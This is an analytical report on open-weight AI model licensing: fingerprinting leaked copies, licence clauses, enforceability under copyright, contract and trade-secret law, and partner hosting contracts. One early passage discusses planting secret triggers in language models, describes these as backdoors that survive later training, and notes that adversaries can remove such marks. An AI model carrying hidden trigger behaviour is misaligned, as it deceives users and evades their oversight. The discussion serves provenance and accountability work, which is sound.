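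Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of prompts needed to guarantee success against K colluders grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, so four colluders require 512 times as many prompts as two. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running K models for every answer costs K times as much.

A developer could do something similar with GaussMark by adding different noise to each copy and testing the leaked model's text against every key. The test would need a much stricter threshold, because a 5% false alarm rate across 2,048 keys would falsely implicate about 100 recipients.

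Even a clear result shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. Somebody may have stolen that copy from the customer, or from the developer, which has every marked version or can recreate it. A customer could reasonably ask for an independent party to hold the list of marks, so that the developer can't change the list after a leak.

### Deliberate removal and hidden behaviour

The survival rates above are for ordinary modifications made without trying to remove the mark. Determined adversaries have removed or suppressed many marks. Nasery and colleagues review several techniques for finding or erasing hidden triggers in language models, and Block and colleagues accept that attackers with substantial resources can defeat watermarks. A fingerprint is therefore most useful against people who are careless or don't know it is there. Finding one can be strong evidence that a model descends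 from the marked original, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

Another objection is to the practice of planting secret prompts itself, because attackers also use it to make a model misbehave on command. Security researchers call a hidden response to a secret trigger a backdoor. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge the connection and cite research showing that backdoors can survive later training as long as nobody knows the trigger. Fingerprints are useful because they can survive in the same way.

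A one-word reply about proteins is harmless in itself, but users have to take the developer's word for it, because publishing the prompts would make them useless. A buyer who scans models for backdoors might reject a marked model, and a tool that removes backdoors might also remove the fingerprint. This is especially concerning for a dual-use model like Larkspur, which security teams would run on their own code.

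The objection is easier to answer for a partner's copy. The contract can state that the copy contains a mark, and an independent party can inspect the prompts and replies. For a public release, the developer should at least announce that it has planted fingerprints and have an outsider confirm that they are harmless. The announcement would prompt some people to look for the fingerprints, but secretly adding behaviour to a model that thousands of others will build on seems worse. GaussMark uses no secret triggers, but it still changes the weights in a way users can't check.

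In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a good test should not alter the model or depend on secrecy. They propose a test that uses traces left by the order of the training data.

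## Writing the licence clause by clause

A fingerprint can help show that Nightjar came from Larkspur, but whether the stranger did anything wrong depends on the terms that came with the download. Most open-weight licences combine a few common kinds of clause. Some limit what anyone may do with the model. Others apply to people who publish a modified version, or fork, because the developer wants its terms to reach whoever downloads the fork. Whether such terms bind someone who never signed anything is a separate legal question.

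### Forbidden uses

The best-known licences with use restrictions are the OpenRAIL (Open Responsible AI Licences) family. Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under one of them, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. It lets people use, change and sell the model, but an attachment lists forbidden uses, such as harming children, defaming people or giving medical advice. The list forbids breaking the law but doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer with a dual-use model would have to write its own list.

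Anyone who publishes a fork under this licence must include the same restrictions in the fork's licence as an enforceable term and tell recipients about them. This is a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. The publisher must also include the original licence, keep its notices and mark the changed files, but can otherwise choose different terms for the fork. A company that offers the model as an online service has the same duties.

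OpenRAIL-M defines a derivative broadly enough to include a model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, so the restrictions are meant to apply to distilled models as well as copies. The licence also gives the licensor a right to restrict misuse remotely, which has little practical value once somebody has downloaded the weights.

Meta lists the forbidden uses of its Llama models in a separate acceptable-use policy, which the licence makes binding. The policy prohibits military uses and creating malware, among many other things. A separate policy is easier to revise than a licence, but recipients have to work out which version applies to their copy.

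Larkspur's ban on cyberattacks needs careful wording. A security team that tests its own company's network does many of the same things as a criminal, so a ban on "offensive cyber activity" would exclude some of the model's most useful customers. The clause could instead forbid accessing systems without their owner's permission. That wording would allow authorised testing, and a court could apply it without deciding what counts as offensive.

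### Names and notices

The Llama 4 licence requires anyone who distributes the model or a fork to include a copy of the licence, keep an attribution notice in a text file and display "Built with Llama" on a related website or product page. The name of a fork, or of any published model trained with Llama's outputs, must begin with "Llama".

Other developers have copied this arrangement. A licence from the Chinese developer MiniMax has nearly the same terms, with "Built with MiniMax AI" on the website and "MiniMax" at the start of the model's name.

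These rules help with tracking because a publisher who follows them publicly records the model's parentage. They work less well when a model has several parents. If a company fine-tunes a Llama model on text generated by a MiniMax model, it may be unable to follow both sets of terms. Llama's terms require a name beginning with "Llama", and MiniMax's arguably require one beginning with "MiniMax", since the company used MiniMax's model to train its own.

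### Limits based on a company's size

Some licences are stricter for large companies than for small ones. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company needs Meta's separate permission if its products had more than 700 million users in the month before the model's release. Only that month counts, so a company that grows past the threshold later doesn't need permission for that version.

Moonshot AI uses much lower thresholds for its Kimi models, and accounts of their effect differ because the terms changed between versions. Kimi K2.5 has the standard MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence, with one added sentence, which a commenter quotes in the Hacker News discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. The sentence doesn't forbid any use, but it requires commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently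 in their interface if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or bring in more than $20 million a month.

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the display rule, with the new name, and adds a requirement for companies that sell access to models. The requirement applies to a company whose customers can control a model's inputs, parameters or training data, for example through a programming interface. If the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the K3 licence is no longer labelled "modified MIT" and that Moonshot describes the model as open weight rather than open source.

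The revenue figure includes everything the corporate group earns, not just its income from K3. A hosting company with $25 million in annual revenue would need an agreement even if only $100,000 of it came from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Other companies host K3 despite the threshold. On 27 July 2026, Willison counted seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

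A coding editor with K3 built into particular features would probably not need the agreement, because the licence's definition of a model service excludes such products. It would still have to display "Kimi K3" once it passed either size limit for the display rule. Neither requirement applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners.

Anyone who publishes a fork of K3 must include Moonshot's copyright notice and the licence text. Both size-based rules also cover derivatives, so a large company can't avoid them by using a fork. People may use K3 for any lawful purpose. The licence's other restrictions protect Moonshot's revenue and name.

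Some of the wording is still unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether the K2 display rule would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on it. He also asked how to count monthly users when the licence lets people pass on their rights to others. K3's exemption for internal use partly answers the first question, but doesn't settle it when a company sells the resulting model, because the exemption ends when outputs or "underlying capabilities" become available to outsiders.

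### Non-commercial licences

The Mistral Research License, introduced in 2024, allows only non-commercial research and personal use. It excludes use by employees in their daily work, and even trial projects that a company hopes to earn money from. People may publish their own forks under different terms, but Mistral's terms still govern the Mistral model they contain. A business that wants to use a fork commercially therefore needs a licence from Mistral, because the fork's publisher cannot grant that right.

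MiniMax went further with M2.7, according to BestHub. Its licence describes itself as similar to MIT's but requires written permission for commercial use, including commercial deployment of a fine-tuned version. A company that reads only the description could wrongly assume that it needs no permission.

Non-commercial terms let researchers study a model while the developer keeps the paying customers. They are a poor fit for safety. They stop a hospital from using Larkspur to check its own software, but a person who attacks the hospital for political reasons may not be using the model commercially.

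### Training other models on the outputs

Some developers forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* lists this restriction among Llama's terms, but in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 licence replaced it with a naming requirement for models trained on Llama's outputs.

A developer's models can come with different rules depending on how a customer gets them. Databricks, a data and AI company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models, their derivatives or their outputs to build or distil a competing model or service. It can suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of doing so. Moonshot's own open licence for Kimi K3 contains no such ban, so a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself may train on the outputs.

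In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching its terms by training their models on Claude's answers. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

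Because Claude is a hosted service, Anthropic could detect the pattern in its own records and close the accounts. Larkspur's developer could put the same ban in its public licence, but it would have no log if a rival generated 16 million answers on the rival's own computers. The developer could only look for traces in the rival's finished model.

A training ban also creates work for people who publish forks. They have to warn their users about the ban and check where their fine-tuning data came from, since other models wrote much of the text now used for fine-tuning.

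### Territory, termination and share-alike

A few licences exclude whole countries. Meta does not license the Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, to companies based in the European Union or people who live there, although Europeans may use products that contain them. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids use and distribution there. Someone who posts a fork of a Hunyuan model on a public website makes it available in all of those places, so to comply they would have to restrict downloads by country.

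Termination clauses determine when a licence holder loses their rights. Meta can end a Llama licence if the holder breaches it, and the holder must then stop using the model and delete it. The holder's rights also end if they sue Meta or anyone else on the grounds that the model or its outputs infringe the holder's intellectual property. A holder who has published a fork would have to take it down, but that wouldn't remove the copies others have already made. Larkspur's developer should at least state whether people who obtained a fork in good faith keep their rights when its publisher loses theirs.

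Share-alike terms, also called copyleft, require anyone who distributes a derivative to use the same licence as the original. Share-alike licences usually also forbid adding restrictions. Flow-down clauses, such as OpenRAIL's, require distributors to pass on certain restrictions but let them choose the other terms.

Cooley warns that share-alike terms can conflict with a company's wish to keep its code secret. Training data can also introduce these terms, because some datasets have Creative Commons licences with a ShareAlike condition. Lawyers wrote that condition for adaptations of creative works, and how it applies to a model trained on ShareAlike data depends on the facts of each case.

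### Licences without use restrictions

Many developers drop nearly all of these clauses. They use MIT or Apache 2.0, two long-established software licences, or OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models. Dolan (2026) compares OpenMDW 1.1 with the two older licences in *For Approval*. He is the Linux Foundation's head of legal programmes and submitted OpenMDW 1.1 for outside review in August 2026.

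| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fork's publisher must do | Include the licence and copyright notice | Include the licence and notices, and mark changed files | Include the licence and any notices that apply |
| Rights it names | No explicit patent or database rights | Copyright and patents | Copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets |
| Rights lost by suing | None | Patent rights, after a claim that the work infringes a patent | All rights, after a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright |
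| Rules for outputs | None stated | None stated | Expressly unrestricted |

OpenMDW grants a longer list of rights because the legal status of weights is in doubt. Dolan told TechTarget that a weights file is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. If he is right, a licence that mentions only copyright may leave people unsure whether it gives them any permission they need. A single OpenMDW licence covers the model, its code, its documentation and any data supplied with it.

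The main argument for permissive terms is that people can use the model without asking a lawyer about each project. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom licences have unfamiliar terms, emphasise restriction and are unclearly drafted, which creates legal risks that a real open source licence doesn't. Permissive terms also leave a fork's publisher with much less to do. But the developer gives up any contractual objection to how people use the model. If someone used Larkspur to attack a hospital, its developer could still report them to the police, but under OpenMDW could not accuse them of breaching the licence.

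A permissive licence doesn't guarantee that later versions will be permissive. Someone can fine-tune a model released under MIT and publish the result with new restrictions, as long as the original notice stays with it.

NVIDIA is the largest company to adopt OpenMDW. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that NVIDIA would use the licence for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families. By August, Dolan counted 19 NVIDIA models under version 1.1, along with six Trinity models that Arcee AI had switched to it and Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 models. The OpenMDW project's own survey, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), found 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers under either version. These models are a tiny part of a repository that holds well over a million.

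Other families have moved to the older permissive licences. DeepSeek switched from a custom licence with use restrictions to MIT for its R1 model in January 2025, and Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 after using its research licence for Large 2. But Moonshot's terms became stricter between K2.5 and K3, so licences are not all becoming more permissive.

### The dispute over OpenMDW

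The Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that approves open source licences, to approve OpenMDW 1.1. A participant in the *For Approval* discussion on OSI's mailing list explained that OSI judges AI licences by both its general definition of open source and its separate definition of open source AI.

Most of the argument was about lawsuits. Version 1.0 ended a person's rights if they claimed in court that the model infringed a patent. Version 1.1 extended this to copyright claims, and it covers lawsuits against anyone, not just the developer.

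Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who took part in the review, considers copyright different from patents because infringing it requires copying. Somebody can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but a developer who trains on another person's code has chosen to copy it. She imagines a programmer who publishes code under the MIT licence and finds that a model developer used it without following even that licence's simple conditions. If the programmer sues, they lose the right to use the model. In her view, this protects a possibly deliberate wrongdoer at the expense of an innocent person.

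Dolan replies that the programmer can still sue, win damages and perhaps stop distribution of the model. They lose only their licence to the model, and he doubts that they would want to keep using something they have told a court is unlawful. He compares this with SCO, a company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while still distributing Linux.

The comparison with SCO is fair for a company that attacks a product while profiting from it. It seems less fair for a small company that has built its business on a fine-tuned version of the model and later discovers that the base model was trained on its code. Other models are available, as Dolan points out, but moving to one means repeating the fine-tuning and testing, so the company with the strongest claim may also have the most to lose by bringing it.

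Moming Duan raised the related difficulty that copyright owners may have to use a model, and so accept its licence, to find out whether it contains their work. They can search ordinary source code for copied lines, but weights are unreadable tables of numbers. Maffulli (2026), in *For Approval*, answers that owners can download the model, test it and then sue, at which point they lose the licence. He compares this to losing the right to use Firefox after suing Mozilla.

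Fontana was more concerned about how much a person could lose. The licence covers "Model Materials", which can include several models and files in different places, so a lawsuit over one model might end someone's rights to the documentation of another. He suggested that developers identify exactly what belongs to each release.

Chestek also objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. She thinks a court could read it as a duty, while Dolan says it only allocates risk. He accepted the criticism of its drafting and offered to publish an explanation, since a revised licence wouldn't change the terms of models already released. That limitation is a good reason to settle the wording before publishing any weights.

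Dolan also pointed to similar clauses in earlier licences that OSI had approved. Fontana disputed one of his examples in the *For Approval* discussion, saying it concerned only patents, and noted that past approvals don't bind OSI. The review was still ongoing at the end of August 2026.

Even if the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves the licence, not every model released under it will be open source. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) also requires developers to release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it.

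### What Nightjar inherits

Suppose a university laboratory made the fine-tuned version of Larkspur that went into Nightjar, and named it Larkspur Redwing. Larkspur's public licence bans cyberattacks, requires everyone to pass that ban on, and has a naming rule like Llama's. The laboratory published Redwing under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial sharing under the same terms.

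| Term | Source | What Nightjar's publisher must do | Can it stand with the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence texts and credit | Both parents | Include both licences, name both makers and describe the changes | Yes |
| Naming rule | Larkspur | Change the name to one beginning with "Larkspur" | Yes |
| Non-commercial use | Redwing | Offer Nightjar for non-commercial use only | Yes |
| Ban on cyberattacks, with flow-down | Larkspur | Put the ban in Nightjar's licence | No |
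| Share-alike | Redwing | Use the same Creative Commons licence and add no restrictions | No |

The last two terms conflict. Larkspur's licence requires the publisher to add a ban on cyberattacks, and Redwing's forbids the publisher from adding any restriction. No wording of Nightjar's licence can satisfy both. Quantizing the model to 4 bits doesn't help, because the copy is still a derivative of both parents.

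The laboratory caused the problem by publishing Redwing without passing on Larkspur's ban. As Dolan explained during the OpenMDW review, a publisher can grant only the rights it holds or can pass through. The laboratory could set terms for its own changes but couldn't release anyone from Larkspur's terms. The stranger may have read only Redwing's licence and seen no mention of cyberattacks, which is why Cooley advises companies to check a modified model's licensing history as well as its current label.

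The simplest solution is for the laboratory to re-release Redwing under terms that include the ban. The stranger could also choose a different fine-tuned version, or publish the merging instructions and let people download both parent models themselves. Keeping the merged model private would also avoid the conflict, because the share-alike and flow-down terms apply only when someone distributes it.

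If Redwing's own changes had been released under MIT or OpenMDW, the stranger could have complied with every term. Nightjar would need a new name, and it would have to carry the notices from both parents and Larkspur's ban on cyberattacks. It could be sold, since neither parent's licence would then forbid commercial use. A revenue threshold like Kimi's would leave most people free to use Nightjar, but a large hosting company would need permission from whichever developer had set the threshold.

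## Whether a licence binds people who never signed it

The terms that Nightjar inherits from its parent models matter only if somebody can enforce them against the stranger who published it. A developer has four main legal routes for doing so. Most of the cases and arguments so far come from the United States, so the table outlines US law.

| Route | What the developer must prove | Usual remedy | Whom it reaches |
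|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns a copyright in the weights, and somebody copied, adapted or distributed them without permission | An order to stop; damages or the infringer's profits | Anyone |
| Contract | The other side agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Compensation; occasionally an order to keep the promise | Only people who agreed |
| Trade secret | The weights were valuable because they were secret, the developer took reasonable steps to protect them, and somebody took or disclosed them improperly | An order to stop; damages | The person who took them, and recipients who knew or should have known |
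| Trademark | It owns the name, and somebody else's use of it is likely to confuse customers | An order to stop using the name; sometimes profits | Anyone who uses the name in trade |

### Copyright and human authorship

A model's developer chooses the data, the architecture and the training method, but an automated process sets the weights, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts well. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so to claim copyright in the weights, a developer would have to show that its choices amount to authorship.

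Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think a licence usually doesn't bind people who never signed it, because copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) compares weights with AI-generated pictures and text, which the US Copyright Office protects only where a person had "creative control" over them. The Office treats a prompt like instructions to a commissioned artist, who makes the expressive decisions. Henderson and Lemley think that choosing training data gives a developer no more control over the individual weights than a prompt gives a user over the output. They also argue that copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

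The best counterargument is an analogy with ordinary software. In 1983 a US appeals court held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* makes a similar comparison about EU law. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates a text that a programmer wrote, whereas training has no such text to translate, which seems to be a real difference.

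A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but taking nearly everything available on the internet is hardly creative. Even a creative selection would not necessarily give the developer rights in the resulting weights.

A developer could also train the model to memorise text it owns, then sue people for copying that text along with the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that US copyright law doesn't settle whether weights are a "copy" of anything, and concludes that a work would at least have to be reliably reproducible from them. Few developers would want to argue that their weights contain copies, because authors are suing them on the theory that models store copies of books and articles. In the debate over OpenMDW, Maffulli described people who believe that weights are a compressed archive of the training data. If they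 are right, whoever created that data has a claim to the weights too.

Official statements in the United States support doubts about copyright in model weights but don't mention weights directly. The Copyright Office reaffirmed in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author, according to Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which denied copyright to a work with no human author, according to a blog post by Ham. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, or for a patent of their own, since they are bare numbers. No US court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent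 in August.

The EU, unlike the United States, has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment. Weights fit this right poorly because the EU's Court of Justice counts investment in collecting existing data but not in creating new data, and training arguably creates the weights. There appears to be no EU ruling on the point.

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, developed a model that applies visual effects to photos. The company behind the B612 app used the model's structure and parameters for similar effects. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin under unfair-competition law but not copyright, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court treated parameters refined through extensive training as a competitive advantage, according to IP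 Helpdesk's summary (2025). That September, China's Supreme People's Court put the case on a list meant to promote consistent rulings, according to the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

The Chinese approach requires neither copyright nor a contract, so it could apply to someone who never signed the licence. But Douyin was suing a commercial rival. A hobbyist who gives a model away may not be competing with anyone, and a developer that has published its weights would find it harder to argue that the copying was unfair.

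### Agreeing to the terms

Whether a downloader has agreed to a contract depends largely on how the developer presents the terms. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user has to accept before continuing, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are merely posted somewhere on the site. Users needn't have read the terms they accept, and Newman and Sawicki (2026) note in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few people do.

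A gated download is good evidence of a contract because the developer can record which account accepted which version of the terms, and when. Henderson and Lemley found that the official downloads of Meta's Llama and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion required users to accept terms in this way.

An open download with a licence file in the folder is closer to browsewrap, and the file is often missing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models on Hugging Face labelled with one of three permissive licences. Only 4.2% came with the full licence text. Among applications that used models with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

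Jewitt and colleagues warn that missing documents may leave users with no permission, because ordinary copyright then applies. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright does not protect weights, the missing documents instead leave users freer.

Alibaba releases its Qwen models mostly under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that the models' documentation doesn't mention the policy. A downloader could reasonably say that they accepted only Apache 2.0.

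Even when a downloader has accepted the terms, a friend who gets the weights from them has promised nothing.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, state law governs contracts, but the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Congress left facts and methods free for everyone to use, and without preemption, private terms could take that freedom away.

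Courts usually decide whether the Copyright Act preempts a contract claim by asking whether the claim contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service, though Genius didn't own the lyrics. In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

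Judges can also ask whether enforcing a contract would frustrate the purpose of copyright law. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used this approach, called conflict preemption, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. The social media company X had sued a business that collected public posts and sold the data. Judge William Alsup gave three reasons for rejecting its claims:

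- Users had given X a licence to their posts, but no right to exclude others from them.
- X's terms would have removed the public's right to make fair use of the posts.
- The terms would have given X control over material that Congress meant to leave free, such as user names.

Henderson and Lemley expect these rules to affect licence terms differently. They think a ban on training competing models is the most vulnerable, because it controls copying and restricts competition. Terms about names, copies and modified versions are also close to copyright. A ban on commercial use is more like a promise to pay, which most courts enforce. Bans on things like malicious code have the best chance of surviving, since a court may see them as protecting public safety. Larkspur's ban on cyberattacks is therefore more likely to survive than its naming term.

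Developers find little help in other laws. The main US hacking statute covers breaking into a computer, and someone who retrains weights they lawfully downloaded hasn't broken into one. The Copyright Office has taken the position that fine-tuning a model in ways that avoid its safeguards doesn't violate the ban on circumventing copy protection.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers and policymakers shouldn't rely much on these licences. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms. But they accept that terms can influence companies that want to avoid a lawsuit, even one they would probably win.

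### The case for enforcement

The strongest reply is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 appeals court decision about a database of telephone listings. The court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings, but still enforced a licence that forbade commercial use. It reasoned that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. Many US courts follow *ProCD*, and a developer with a clickwrap licence and weights that copyright doesn't protect is in much the same position as ProCD was.

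*Bright Data* is also weaker authority than it may seem. It is a trial court's decision, and the law firm Skadden (2024) called it arguably a significant departure from earlier cases. Law professor Guy Rub welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* on Eric Goldman's blog, but noted that the region's appeals court had often held that the Copyright Act's express preemption rule did not defeat contract claims. X was also trying to control other people's posts, whereas a developer has at least produced its own weights. Judge Alsup said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which would describe the agreement with Larkspur's partner.

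In March 2026 another judge of the same court found that the Copyright Act did not preempt Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic, which Reddit accuses of scraping its site to train Claude. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reports that she returned the case to state court. She did not decide whether Anthropic had breached Reddit's terms. Anthropic had argued that the claims should be treated as copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley had anticipated this difficulty for AI companies, which want courts to enforce their own terms but not those of the websites they train on.

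Supporters of open-weight licences also cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 decision on open source software. A federal appeals court held that someone who ignored the licence's conditions, such as giving credit, could be infringing copyright. The owner didn't need a signed agreement, because without the licence the user had no right to copy the code. This reasoning applies only if the code is protected by copyright.

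Even if copyright protects weights, not every licence term is a condition whose breach counts as infringement. In 2010 an appeals court held that people who used automated players in *World of Warcraft* broke the game's terms but didn't infringe its copyright, because the ban wasn't connected to copying or any other exclusive right. Larkspur's rule about keeping notices on distributed copies resembles the conditions in *Jacobsen*, but its ban on cyberattacks looks more like the ban on automated players. If so, the ban on cyberattacks would be only a contractual promise.

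Some open source supporters are trying to enforce a licence purely as a contract. The Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio under the GPL, a share-alike software licence, and asked the court to order the release of source code rather than award damages. In *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, Meeker (2024) reported that the case was awaiting trial in state court. A win for the Conservancy would help show that open licences can be contracts, but it wouldn't make a licence binding on someone who had never accepted it.

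### Trade secrets and publication

Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers can be a trade secret, because customers see only the model's outputs. The law protects the secret as long as the developer takes reasonable steps to keep it. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can obtain them lawfully, so they are no longer secret. A use restriction doesn't change this, because it limits what people may do with the weights but doesn't require them to keep the weights confidential.

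If weights leak, however, the developer can sue the person who leaked them and any recipients who knew or should have known they were leaked. It has to act quickly, because once copies are widespread, it may no longer be able to enforce secrecy against anyone else.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still protect its unpublished training data and methods as trade secrets. The partner's private fine-tuned version of Larkspur can also be a trade secret, even though its base model is public. But US trade secret law allows reverse engineering, so it offers little protection against people who learn about a model by studying its answers.

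### The model's name

A trademark protects a name that identifies who made a product. If somebody sells an altered model as "Larkspur" and buyers are likely to think the original developer made it, the developer can seek a court order against that use, even without a contract with the seller or copyright in the weights. Permissive licences often leave this right with the developer. OpenMDW, for example, excludes trademarks from the rights it grants, according to TechTarget.

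Trademark law doesn't help much with Nightjar, because the stranger changed the name. It can stop people from using "Larkspur" misleadingly, but it doesn't generally make them use it. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a false-origin claim against a company that had copied a television series with an expired copyright and sold it as its own. The Court didn't want trademark law to create a permanent duty to credit the creators of uncopyrighted works. A developer whose weights have no copyright would face the same objection.

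Trademark also cannot remove the weights themselves. A publisher who loses the case can rename the model and continue.

### Proving a loss

Suppose the first downloader accepts a licence that forbids attacks, then uses Larkspur to attack a hospital. The breach may be obvious, but the hospital has suffered the loss, not the developer. The developer gave the model away, so it hasn't lost a fee. It might claim damage to its reputation, but would have to show how much of that damage the breach caused.

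Judge Alsup rejected X's contract claim partly for lack of damage. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes him as saying that California law doesn't allow a claim for a breach that caused no damage.

Losses from breaches of commercial terms are easier to value. If a hosting company should have bought a $200,000 licence and didn't, the developer has lost $200,000. Developers therefore have a stronger financial reason to enforce terms that protect their revenue than terms that protect the public.

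If copyright covered model weights, it would help a developer act against people who never signed the licence. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss, although the owner must normally have registered the work before the infringement began. A court could also order an infringer to stop using the model or take it down.

### From Larkspur to Nightjar

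Suppose the first downloader accepted Larkspur's terms on the developer's website, then uploaded the weights elsewhere without including the licence. The stranger used that copy to make Nightjar, and a criminal later downloaded Nightjar to attack a hospital. None of the three used Larkspur's name.

| Person | Contract claim | Copyright claim, if weights qualify | Trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|---|
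| Partner | Strong | Yes, for copying outside the agreement | Only for material that is still confidential |
| First downloader | Plausible, but preemption and proof of loss are problems | Yes, for distributing without the licence | No |
| Stranger | None | Yes, for copying and distributing without permission | No |
| Criminal | None | Perhaps for the copying; probably not for the attack | No |

The developer's case is strongest against the partner, which negotiated and signed its contract. The developer could also argue that the first downloader broke the flow-down clause. But that clause controls redistribution, so a court that follows the *Genius* decision might treat it as an attempt to recreate copyright.

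The developer's case against the stranger depends almost entirely on whether copyright covers weights. If it does, the stranger needed permission to copy Larkspur, and the developer could seek a court order to take Nightjar down. If it doesn't, the stranger needed no permission, and putting the licence back into the folder might not change that, since a person who doesn't need a licence can ignore the offer of one. No US court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

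A criminal who attacks a hospital has broken the law, whatever the licence says. Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation to licences for deciding which uses of a model to forbid, because legislation also applies to people who never agreed to a licence.

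## Setting terms for partners who host or hold the weights

Larkspur's developer has a signed contract with its hosting partner, but it can enforce the contract only if it finds out about breaches, and that depends largely on where the weights are. There are three main arrangements:

- **Resale:** the partner sells access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers.
- **Sealed hosting:** the model runs on the partner's machines, but encryption and special hardware prevent the partner from reading the weights.
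- **Delivered weights:** the partner has an ordinary copy, which it can run, change and duplicate.

All three need a contract that covers much the same matters. It has to specify who may use the model and for what, whether the partner may fine-tune it, and who owns the result. It also has to cover logs, audits, notice of incidents, and the partner's right to give others access, as well as what happens if another company buys the partner, when the developer can suspend the service, and what the partner must delete when the contract ends.

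### Reselling access

In a resale arrangement, the developer can enforce most of the terms through its own logs and account controls. Fine-tuning also takes place on the developer's servers, so customers can't take the tuned model's weights elsewhere, even if they own their training data and have sole use of the model.

If a reseller sends every customer's requests through one account, however, the developer can see a suspicious prompt but not which customer sent it. The contract can require the reseller to label requests with a code unique to each customer and to identify the customer in an investigation. It should also state whether customers may resell access, and require the reseller to include the developer's usage rules in its customer terms.

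The developer also can't see what the reseller does with the model's answers. The reseller could save them and use them to train a competing model, and the requests would look like ordinary customer traffic. An audit of the reseller's stored data and training records might reveal this, but few companies want to show those to a competitor.

That risk grows if a rival buys the reseller. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's weights, also resold access to OpenAI's models. In August 2026 SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the competing Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock (Shah and Kalia, Reuters, 2026).

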